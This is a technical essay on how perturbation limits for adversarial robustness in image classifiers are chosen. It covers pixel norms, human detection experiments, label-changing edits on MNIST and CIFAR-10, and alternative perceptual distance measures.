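In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) draw similar distinctions based on what an attacker may do. They prefer the word "indistinguishable" for the strictest case because it makes the comparison with the starting image explicit. They also allow for degrees, since some attackers would benefit from a change that people notice less often, even if they still notice it sometimes.

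When researchers explain the robustness requirement in words, they usually say it concerns undetectable changes. If nobody can tell the changed image from the original, it should also pass the other three tests. But a person can fail to detect a change and still respond to it. Gilmer and colleagues, citing Elsayed and colleagues, note that adversarial changes may also fool people who have only a limited time to look. An experimenter therefore has to test detection and labelling separately.

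A labelling test also has to allow for guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an interface that shows one picture at a time, with a button for each of ten classes and another marked "Cannot tell". Without that button, people who could make out nothing would have to guess, and the roughly 10% of guesses that were right would count as recognition.

### Visible changes inside the limit, subtle ones outside it

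A pixel norm compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the original, so a slight movement of the whole picture can measure as a large change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people can hardly distinguish a slightly rotated or shifted image from the original, although the change can be large in any of the usual norms.

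If a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture is black on the left half and white on the right, shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black. The column's 32 pixels have three colour values each, and all 96 values change by the full range, so the ℓ∞ size of the change is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 size is √96, or 9.8, while a change within the ℓ∞ limit can have an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74. If the picture instead consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same shift reverses every value, and the ℓ2 size reaches 55.4, the largest possible for an image with 3,072 values.

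It is just as easy to construct a change that stays within the limit but is visible. Suppose a photograph includes a patch of evenly grey sky, with every value at 128. If a large letter-shaped area of the sky is brightened by eight steps and the rest is darkened by eight, the change is within 8/255, but the letter differs from the sky around it by 16 steps. CIEDE2000, a formula that printers and display makers use to compare two colours, gives a difference of about 6 on a standard display. According to the customary bands in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a difference below 1 is imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance.

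The same formula shows that a fixed number of brightness steps does not correspond to a fixed visual difference.

| Grey value before and after | Steps | CIEDE2000 difference |
|---|---|---|
| 128 → 129 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 128 → 132 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 128 → 136 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 0 → 8 | 8 | 1.3 |

These figures apply to flat areas of colour. Most attacks produce changes that look more like fine noise, which can be much harder to see, but the robustness requirement covers both that noise and the letter in the sky.

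The ℓ2 norm has a similar weakness. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1, which gives an ℓ2 size of √3, or about 1.73. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives 1.74. The two changes are almost the same size, although a white dot on a black background looks nothing like a faint overall brightening.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, examine the same problem for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all the values. An attack can use its ℓ1 budget to change a few values a lot or many values slightly. They kept the total budget of standard attacks fixed and limited how far any one value could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset, limits of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%, and the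 change spread over nearly three times as many values. So attacks with the same budget and nearly the same success can produce very different patterns.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the general objection that closeness in a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Human judgement could still roughly follow one of the norms, and *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment to check this. Participants started from a photograph and strengthened a pattern of change until they could just tell the result from the original. They repeated this with other patterns, including one from a projected gradient attack.

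The just-visible changes varied in ℓ2 size from pattern to pattern, whereas they would all have had about the same size if people judged changes by that norm. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms failed in the same way. The ℓ0 norm failed too, because the patterns altered very different numbers of values, yet each had its own strength at which people began to see it. One photograph is enough to reject the hypothesis that a norm predicts visibility for every image and pattern, but not to establish how large the mismatch usually is.

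### How image size changes the limit

The ℓ2 size of an even change grows with the image, but its ℓ∞ size does not. For an image with n values, the two sizes of any change δ satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖δ‖∞.

The ℓ2 size reaches the right-hand side when every value changes by the same amount. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the maximum ℓ2 sizes are as follows.

| Colour image | Values | Largest ℓ2 size within 8/255 | A white square on black with about the same ℓ2 size |
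|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 1 pixel |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 7 × 7 pixels |

An ℓ2 radius of 12.2 on the larger image would therefore permit a white square of 49 pixels, which is clearly visible. Keeping the radius at 1.74 makes the requirement very mild for changes spread evenly over the whole image, since each value could move by only about 1.1 brightness steps. The ImageNet certificates of Hu and colleagues at an ℓ2 radius of 1 allow even less. A change of that size spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image moves each value by two-thirds of a step, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

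The number of pixels in an image also affects how large the noise looks on a screen. If a 32 by 32 image and a 224 by 224 image fill the same area, each pixel of the smaller image is seven times as wide, and so is each speck of noise. The interface in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* enlarges every picture to 256 by 256 pixels without smoothing, so each CIFAR-10 pixel becomes a sharp-edged block of 64 pixels. Most image viewers smooth a picture when enlarging it, which would blur some of the noise. A claim that people cannot see a change of 8/255 is incomplete unless it specifies the size and method of display.

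### How a detection experiment would set a radius

Vision scientists usually test what people can see by making them choose between options, because cautious and confident observers give different answers when asked whether they can see the same thing. In *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024), an observer sees an original photograph and a distorted version together, in random order, and has to pick the distorted one. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time. As the distortion grows, the share of correct answers rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and the detection threshold is the point where it passes 75%.

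To set an ℓ∞ radius in this way, an experimenter would show the original next to versions with changes of, say, 1/255 to 16/255, fit the curve and read off the threshold. But a change at the 75% threshold is not invisible. Suppose an observer sees the difference on a share s of the trials and guesses on the rest. The share of correct answers is then

s + (1 − s) / 2,

which equals 75% when s is one half. At the usual threshold, the observer sees the change on every second trial. A radius for changes that people cannot see has to be lower, at a point where the answers are close to chance.

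Showing that answers are close to chance takes many trials. The 2024 experiment tested 20 levels of distortion, with 15 repetitions for each of five observers, which gave 1,500 choices in total and 75 per level. With 75 guesses, luck can easily move the score 11 percentage points up or down. Fitting a curve works around this by combining data from all the levels. Measuring the score at a single level to within two points would take about 2,400 choices.

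Whether people would notice a change also depends on the image and how they view it. Texture hides changes, an effect called masking, so grain that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in foliage. People are more likely to find a difference if they look for longer, and a better screen shows finer differences. A shift that people might miss when the two versions are side by side becomes obvious when they flip between them in the same place.

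A harder problem is that one ℓ∞ radius has to serve for every image and every pattern of change. To exclude all visible changes, the radius must be small enough for the most visible pattern on the plainest image, such as the letter in the grey sky. A radius that small would also leave out many changes that people cannot see, so a classifier could pass and still fail on some of them. To include all invisible changes, the radius must be large enough for small shifts and for the least visible pattern on the busiest image. It would then admit plainly visible changes too, and a failure on one of those would not show that the classifier breaks the requirement as people state it in words.

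### What people detect at 8/255 and 16/255

Several research groups have tested people on images that real attacks produced. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues showed participants 50 images one at a time, half of them altered, and asked them to label each "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of participants. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), participants made a three-way choice about photographs of faces, so guessing would give 33% correct.

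| ℓ∞ limit | Zhao and colleagues: altered images flagged | Zhao and colleagues: clean images flagged | Face study: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Not tested | Not tested | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 88.3% |

The face study supports calling 4/255 invisible under its conditions, since the answers were almost at chance. At 8/255 they were well above it.

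The results of Zhao and colleagues look more favourable to the attacker, and they stress that 58% of the altered images passed at 16/255. But participants in a yes-or-no task can choose how readily to say "perturbed", and these participants were reluctant. Signal detection theory corrects for this by comparing the two rates:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of altered images flagged) − Φ⁻¹(share of clean images flagged),

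where Φ⁻¹ again converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. Here it is about 0.9 at 8/255 and 1.9 at 16/255. Under the theory's usual assumptions, people with this sensitivity would pick the altered image out of a pair 73% of the time at 8/255 and 90% of the time at 16/255. The first figure is almost exactly the conventional detection threshold. These are rough estimates from averaged rates, and seeing the original could make the task easier still.

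However, the experimenters had told participants to look for alterations. People who see an image in daily life get no such warning and would presumably notice fewer.

Clean images are essential in such a test. In the 2025 survey that uses 8/255 as its example of a heavily altered image, 330 people each judged ten pictures in five versions: the original and versions altered by 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Anyone who always answered "perturbed" would be right 80% of the time. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), whose participants decided whether two images were the same or different, includes identical pairs for this reason. Participants called 4.1% of the identical pairs different, so if they called about 4% of an attack's pairs different, that would mean nobody saw the changes.

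The kind of attack can affect how visible the changes are more than the limit does. Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255. They told participants that half the images were altered and asked them to pick those 20, although all 40 were altered. Because participants had to pick half the images, the average over the four attacks had to be 50%, so the results rank the attacks but don't measure detection rates.

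| Attack | ℓ1 size, scaled for image size | ℓ2 size, scaled for image size | Share of its images picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.060 | 0.061 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.031 | 0.037 | 30% |

AnyAttack's changes were slightly smaller than SSA-CWA's in both norms, but people picked AnyAttack's images far more often. M-Attack-V2 made larger changes than M-Attack, and people picked the two about equally. The study had only ten participants, but the 30-point gap between AnyAttack and SSA-CWA is large compared with the variation that Zhao and colleagues report.

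*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a test in which eight people judged single images "original" or "modified". They accepted 91.5% of the clean images as original, compared with 57.0% of the images modified by DiffAttack and 11.5% and 19.2% of those modified by two attacks that work directly on pixels. The participants therefore caught more than 80% of the images from each pixel-based attack, although papers in this field often describe adversarial changes as imperceptible.

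Some recent papers measure distortion without calling it invisible. In *RAID*, a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) report SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. It averages 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. They don't call any of these changes imperceptible, because SSIM measures distortion without showing at what point people begin to notice it. Shirian and colleagues give the same caution about their own distortion measurements.

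Kamal and colleagues asked six US election-security experts where to set the limits for classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The classifiers use grey images of 40 by 50 pixels. The experts looked at printed examples at six strengths for each type of attack and chose the "imperceivable" strength by majority vote. They chose 16/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2, 20 for ℓ1 and a single pixel for ℓ0. The ℓ∞ limit is twice the CIFAR-10 standard, which is reasonable because the change has to be unsuspicious, in the terms used above, rather than undetectable. Voters have no clean copy to compare the ballot with, and the attacker only has to keep them from thinking that someone has marked or tampered with it.

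However, the panel's choices are inconsistent when treated as limits. An ℓ1 limit of 20 permits any change to 20 pixels, even turning them all from white to black. Yet for ℓ0 attacks, which change a set number of pixels, the experts chose a limit of one pixel when the next option was ten. The ℓ1 attack had spread its changes in a way that the experts found acceptable, while the ℓ0 attack had produced conspicuous dots. The experts judged the examples they were shown, but a robustness requirement with an ℓ1 radius of 20 would also cover the dots.

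## Can a permitted change alter the true label?

A limit that permits visible changes may also permit changes to what the picture shows. The specification makes no exception for these, so if a permitted change turns a 3 into an 8, the classifier must still label the image a 3 to pass.

### When the picture changes and the answer does not

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change to an image semantic if it alters the label given by the labelling oracle and a nuisance if it doesn't. An ordinary adversarial example is the result of a nuisance change that alters the classifier's prediction. If a semantic change leaves the prediction unchanged, the result is an invariance-based adversarial example.

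To show how much an image can change without affecting a classifier's scores, researchers built a network that can also run in reverse. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, from which it can recompute the image exactly. A thousand of these numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first. The network was about as accurate as VGG19, a widely used classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary network.

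Those changes had no size limit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added one, because without it the attack is trivial: to attack a picture of an 8, one can hand over any other digit that the classifier happens to mistake for an 8. In their definition, x is an image that the classifier labels correctly, and the changed image x* must satisfy

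h(x*) = h(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The oracle must also give x* some label, so an image reduced to unreadable noise does not count. They write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives the image a new correct label:

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ for which O(x + δ) is a label other than t.

If the radius is below ε*(x), no permitted change alters the image's true class, although one may still make the image unrecognisable. If the radius is ε*(x) or larger, the specification requires the classifier to give at least one wrong answer. ε*(x) varies between images and is close to zero for a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8, so even a small radius can be too large.

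### Too sensitive or too insensitive

Choosing a radius would be easier if every image with the same label as x were closer to x than every image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with the oracle, and prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. When a distance is misaligned, there is some image x with a differently labelled neighbour x₂ at distance ε*(x) and an image x₁ that is further away but has the same label as x. No radius then deals properly with both:

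- If the radius is below ε*(x), the perturbation set contains neither image. A classifier can meet the specification and still mislabel x₁, which makes it too sensitive.
- If the radius is large enough to cover x₁, it covers x₂ as well. The classifier must then give x₂ the label of x, which makes it too insensitive.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. They then added random noise of the same size to the original. A classifier's label should change in the first case but not the second, yet an ℓ2 limit permits both changes or neither. They call the noise imperceptible, but it may be visible, since it would move a typical pixel value in a 224 by 224 image by about 12 brightness steps. Even so, the noisy image still clearly shows a goldfinch. The same problem arises wherever the object is small, because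 covering it up requires only a small ℓ2 change.

The large radius causes the more serious problem, because no classifier can meet that specification and also label x₂ correctly. The small-radius specification does not constrain the label of x₁, but a perfect classifier would meet it and still label x₁ correctly. On logical grounds alone, a small radius supplemented by other tests is therefore the better choice. Experiments are needed to determine whether training for a small radius does any harm.

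*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows with an artificial problem that a classifier can fail in both ways at once. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify the sphere, but it ignores ten of the coordinates. It is still almost always right on ordinary test points, because those ten contribute little to the distance from the centre. By changing only the ignored coordinates, an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere until the classifier wrongly answers "inner". Someone who looked only for this second kind of failure, the ordinary adversarial example, would find the classifier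 perfectly robust on the inner sphere.

### People relabel MNIST digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether real perturbation sets contain label-changing images by making candidates and showing them to people. They drew 100 MNIST test images at random for each of two norms, ℓ∞ and ℓ0. For each image, a program rotated training digits of other classes by up to 20 degrees and shifted, slanted or resized them to find one that closely matched the original. Under ℓ∞, it blended the original towards that digit as far as the limit allowed. Under ℓ0, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and kept only those that seemed necessary to change the digit. One team member also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

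Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, so careless participants do not explain the relabelling.

| Limit | Made by | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average for the successes | Program | 55% |
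| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The gap between 37% and 88% at the larger radius shows how much the automated search missed. All these percentages are lower limits on how often a label-changing image exists, because a more skilful editor might have succeeded where this one failed.

The team then ran the images through a network by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the automated images, it gave the original test label 96% of the time, but its answers matched people's labels only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, they matched 12% of the time. These match rates follow almost directly from how often people changed the label, which was 37% of the time for the automated images and 88% for the handmade ones, because a classifier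 that always gives the original label matches people exactly when they keep that label.

The proof correctly guarantees that the network gives the dataset's label on every permitted image, including images that people read as another digit. Under the oracle definition, the same network's robust accuracy at this radius could be at most about 12%, allowing for sampling error in a sample of 50.

One classifier in the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues keeps its answer through such large changes by turning every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before passing the digit to a network. At a radius of 0.4, a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6, so no permitted change to a purely black-and-white digit affects what the network receives. But if someone dims a 1 to 0.6 and paints in the missing strokes of a 4 at 0.4, people can read the 4 while the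 network still receives the original 1.

Neither this trick nor any other works at a radius of 0.5, because a uniformly grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is then within the limit for every possible picture. The specification would require the classifier to call the grey image a 3 because of one test image and an 8 because of another. A radius of 0.4 is close to the point where the specification contradicts itself.

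Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because MNIST contains only centred, straightened and almost purely black-and-white digits. Features with little bearing on a digit's identity can therefore still predict its label. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than one half. This number should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and changes of 0.4 barely alter it. Training for a large radius favours features like this one. When the team added small rotations and shifts to the training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, though networks trained for large radii still did worse than one with no defence.

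### Does this matter beyond MNIST?

Changes of 0.3 or 0.4 are plainly visible, so the experiment barely challenges the requirement as people state it in words, which covers only imperceptible changes. It shows that a large pixel radius can't stand in for imperceptibility.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image dataset with strongly robust classifiers. They argue that other datasets will show the same trade-off once their classifiers become robust enough. For CIFAR-10, they cite defences that target an ℓ∞ radius of 32/255, and work by Sharif and colleagues (2018) in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. Both values are at least three times the usual limit.

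Their evidence that small radii also do harm is more worrying but less secure. They trained MNIST networks for radii from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the images that people had relabelled. Agreement with people's labels fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained for radii under 0.1 agreed less than the undefended network. A network trained for 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more. Ordinary robustness, unlike this harm, did not extend beyond the training radius. A network trained for 0.3 scored 92% under attack at 0.3 and 7% at 0.4.

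However, few images were relabelled, as only 21 of the 100 automated images at radius 0.3 met the 70% rule. The undefended network also agreed with people on only a third of the relabelled images at that radius, so robust training worsened a fault that already existed.

### CIFAR-10 at the usual radius

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the same problem at 8/255, where it would affect the main public benchmark. AutoAttack had made their best network mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team classified the altered versions of these images and marked each answer as low or high confidence, then did the same for the originals. They also used GPT-4 as a fourth rater for the altered images.

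An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had turned the original object into a recognisable bird, deer or dog. The other invalid images were too muddled to show a clear object.

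The three people gave the original label for about 64% of the altered images on average. To turn this into an accuracy for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 altered images correctly, as the network had. That gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%.

Nobody checked the 7,371 images, and some may also show the wrong object. In those cases, the network's "correct" answer would be an invariance-based failure that the benchmark counts as a success. Because the 90.46% figure assumes that people would label all 7,371 correctly, it is an upper estimate of these people's accuracy on the altered images. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them.

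Other features of the study push the estimate the opposite way. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to read even before an attack. Average accuracy on the altered images was 25% lower than on the originals. If that means percentage points, people got about 89% of the originals right, and the same calculation for unaltered images gives 97%. The attack would then account for about 6.5 of the 9.5 points lost, and the rest would be ordinary mistakes. Three raters from the team that proposed the explanation are also a weak basis for a general figure, as Bartoldson and colleagues accept. They have put some of the images in a public quiz so that others can try.

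Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 7,371 / 9,273, or 79.49%. The correction could only raise the score, because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. It also removes too much, because the network might still fail on some of the removed images under a different permitted change. If the attack made a horse look like a dog, for example, another permitted change might mislead the network while leaving the horse recognisable. A fairer test would search again for a valid counterexample, with a person judging each attempt.

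### The plateau near 90%

The same paper has a second, independent reason to expect a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the kind that researchers use to predict the performance of language models:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. With unlimited parameters and perfect synthetic images, the first two terms vanish, leaving a loss of E, estimated at 0.48. A straight line fitted to the observed losses and accuracies converts this loss to an accuracy of 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%. Reaching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024.

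The plateau closely matches the human figure of 90.46%, but neither number is precise enough to rely on. The best network reached 74%, so the plateau is extrapolated from results far below it. A variant of the formula in the same paper gives E = 0.52, which the same line converts to about 87%. Even an exact match would not show that the images networks would still get wrong at the plateau are the ones people misread.

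The figure for humans may also change as networks improve. It describes images made to fool one network, and attacks on a more robust network may produce images that look more like the wrong object.

### Why attacks on robust networks mislead people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network using 224-by-224-pixel photographs, then asked online participants to sort the resulting images into nine kinds of animal. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second. Attacks on the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers at any ℓ2 size up to 30. With attacks of size 30 on a network trained for a radius of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared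 with 11% by chance.

The effect was much the same at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so the short display does not explain it. The changes had an ℓ2 size of 30, which is ten times the network's training radius and about two and a half times the most that the usual benchmark's ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows on an image of this size. The result is therefore only limited evidence about that benchmark. Gaziv and colleagues call the changes small because random noise of the same size does not change people's answers.

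This result explains why it took so long to notice that a permitted change can alter the true label. The early attacks targeted ordinary networks and found changes that looked like faint noise, even though the perturbation sets at the larger radii had contained label-changing images all along.

There is little later evidence at 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at EPFL where the audience saw two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network did. Two images are enough to show that such cases exist, but too few to estimate how common they are.

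Robust classifiers also disagree with people about images that aren't altered photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each. All four classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than other participants' majority choice did. Meeting the specification around photographs evidently does not make a classifier draw category boundaries where people do.

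The attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* makes large, visible changes to an image while keeping the network's original answer. This failure is related to invariance-based examples but falls outside their definition because the changed image has no label. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 size of 16, the attacked network still gave every image its original correct label with nearly full confidence, while a second network recognised only about half. The gap between the attacked network and five human volunteers was similar. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful.

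### A limit on every classifier

So far the trouble has come from particular radii and datasets. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit that applies to any classifier whatever. They consider all possible images of n by n pixels with h colour values per pixel, and any class that contains at most half of them. At most one of a classifier's classes can be larger than that. For any share r, fewer than r of the images in the class keep their label under every change to as many as

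2 + n × √(h × ln(2/r) / 2)

values. For CIFAR-10's format, n is 32 and h is 3. Setting r to 1% gives 92, so for more than 99% of the images in the class, changing at most 92 of the 3,072 values is enough to alter the answer.

For example, every black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels could be labeled "light" if more than half its pixels are white and "dark" otherwise. A random image has close to 512 white pixels, and about 95% of images are within 32 of that number. Flipping 33 pixels can therefore change the label of nearly any image. In a space with so many dimensions, almost every member of a set lies near its edge, however the images are divided.

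The theorem has weaker implications for the usual specifications than its title suggests. For ℓ2 changes, a companion result gives a limit of about 3.7 for CIFAR-10's format at the same 1%. This is more than twice the largest ℓ2 size possible within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and far above the certified radii of 36/255 and 108/255. As p increases, the limit approaches 1, the full brightness range. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is impossible.

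The theorem also counts every possible image equally, and nearly all of them look like television static. Photographs are such a small fraction that they could all be among the 1% of exceptions, so a classifier could be perfectly robust around every photograph ever taken without contradicting the theorem. Dai and Gifford contrast their result with earlier work that covers only the images a given generative model can produce. Those images are closer to natural ones, but the limits found in that work depend on the model.

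The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who labels each image on a screen or leaves it unlabelled. If that person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, because they are static, then most of the labelled images are a small change away from an unlabelled one. Their example of a small change is adding a line drawing of a parachute, which alters few pixels but is easy to see against either a photograph or static. Under the theorem, any change of answer counts as a lack of robustness, even when the new answer is correct because a parachute has been added. Dai and Gifford conclude that a vision system that matched human judgement should not resist every small change.

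## Can a better measure of visual similarity replace pixel distance?

The robustness specification uses a norm limit only to determine which changed images belong to the perturbation set. Any other rule could replace it, and researchers have proposed many. Four tests help to judge them.

- Changes that people find equally hard to see should get about the same value.
- The set should exclude edits that change the true label.
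- The measure should hold up when someone deliberately searches for images on which it goes wrong.
- A program should be able to search the set for counterexamples and, ideally, prove that it contains none.

Pixel norms do poorly on the first test, and also on the second when the radius is large. Their errors on the third are at least easy to bound, since nobody can see a change of 1/255. They do best on the fourth, because an ℓ∞ limit just sets a lower and an upper bound on each pixel value.

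### Structure and colour

SSIM, the similarity score used earlier to describe distortion at 8/255, compares small windows of the two images. Let a and b be the average brightness of a window before and after the change, v and w the variances of its values, and c their covariance, which is high when the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places. The score is

SSIM = (2ab + 6.5)(2c + 58.5) / ((a² + b² + 6.5)(v + w + 58.5)),

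with brightness on the scale from 0 to 255. The two constants prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over its windows.

| Original window | Change of eight steps | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey, 128 | Every value rises | 0.998 |
| Flat grey, 128 | Half the values rise and half fall, at random | 0.48 |
| Texture with a standard deviation of 40 | Half the values rise and half fall, at random | 0.98 |

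All three changes have an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. SSIM correctly treats noise in a clear sky as worse than the same noise in foliage, which no norm can do. But because SSIM averages over windows, it can underrate a noticeable change that affects only a few of them. In the earlier example of a faint letter in a grey sky, only windows that cross the letter's outline score much below 0.998. If a tenth of all windows cross it, the average is still about 0.95, compared with 0.48 for fine noise over the whole sky, although people would probably notice the letter first. SSIM also compares each position with the same position in the original, so shifting one-pixel stripes sideways by a pixel gives a score close to −1, the lowest possible.

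Colour formulas such as CIEDE2000 correct a different fault, which is that equal brightness steps are not equally visible. A colour-difference limit of 1 lets a grey value of 128 change by about two steps and a black one by about six. For grey images, the limit becomes a box with sides of different lengths, which is convenient for proofs. But the formula compares each pixel separately, so it cannot distinguish the letter from noise of the same strength.

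### Moving brightness instead of changing it

A specification can cover small shifts by listing them, for example as every rotation of up to ten degrees combined with every shift of up to two pixels. Three numbers describe such a change, so a program can try a fine grid of values. When Tramèr and colleagues tested MNIST networks against combined attacks, they tried every rotation and shift in such a grid and ran 100 gradient steps from each. More flexible spatial attacks move every pixel by its own small amount. None of these sets contains faint noise, so they can supplement a norm limit but not replace it.

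The Wasserstein distance measures both kinds of change with one number. It considers every way of turning one image into the other by moving brightness between pixels. For each way, it multiplies the amount of brightness moved by how far it moves and adds up the results. The distance between the images is the smallest such total. For example, if a black image has a single white pixel of brightness 1, shifting that pixel three pixels to the right produces an image at distance 3 from the original.

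| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The white pixel moves one place | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| The white pixel moves ten places | 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| A tenth of its brightness moves one place | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The first two changes are the same size under the norms, but the longer move has ten times the transport cost. A transport plan cannot create or destroy brightness, so researchers usually rescale both images to the same total brightness first. After this rescaling, dimming a whole image by half has a transport cost of zero.

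This measure can still give a smaller distance for an edit that changes the label than for a harmless one. An MNIST digit has a total brightness of about 100 white pixels, so shifting the whole digit by one pixel gives a distance of about 100 × 1 = 100 and leaves the label unchanged. Suppose that turning a 3 into an 8 by closing its two gaps takes six white pixels' worth of brightness, each moved three pixels. The distance is then only 6 × 3 = 18, so any limit that allows the shift also allows the new digit.

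The Wasserstein distance is more practical for attacks and proofs than it looks. A transport plan is a list of amounts subject to linear conditions, which suits the optimisation solvers used for verification. The list has 784² = 614,656 entries for an MNIST image, but allowing moves only within a five-by-five neighbourhood reduces it to at most 19,600.

### Distances from inside a network

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images using the numbers, called activations, that a neural network computes from them. Each layer produces a list of activations for every position in the image. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins all of an image's lists, across all layers, into one. The LPIPS distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images' joined lists.

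For example, suppose a layer has four positions with two activations at each, and a change affects only one position, turning (3, 4) into (4, 3). Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.283 apart. Dividing by √4 gives a contribution of 0.141. If the change had turned (3, 4) into (6, 8), the contribution would be zero, because the activations would have kept the same proportions.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* replaces the norm limit with a limit on this distance. The original LPIPS also weights the activations using human judgements, but the paper omits these weights so that its method does not need such data.

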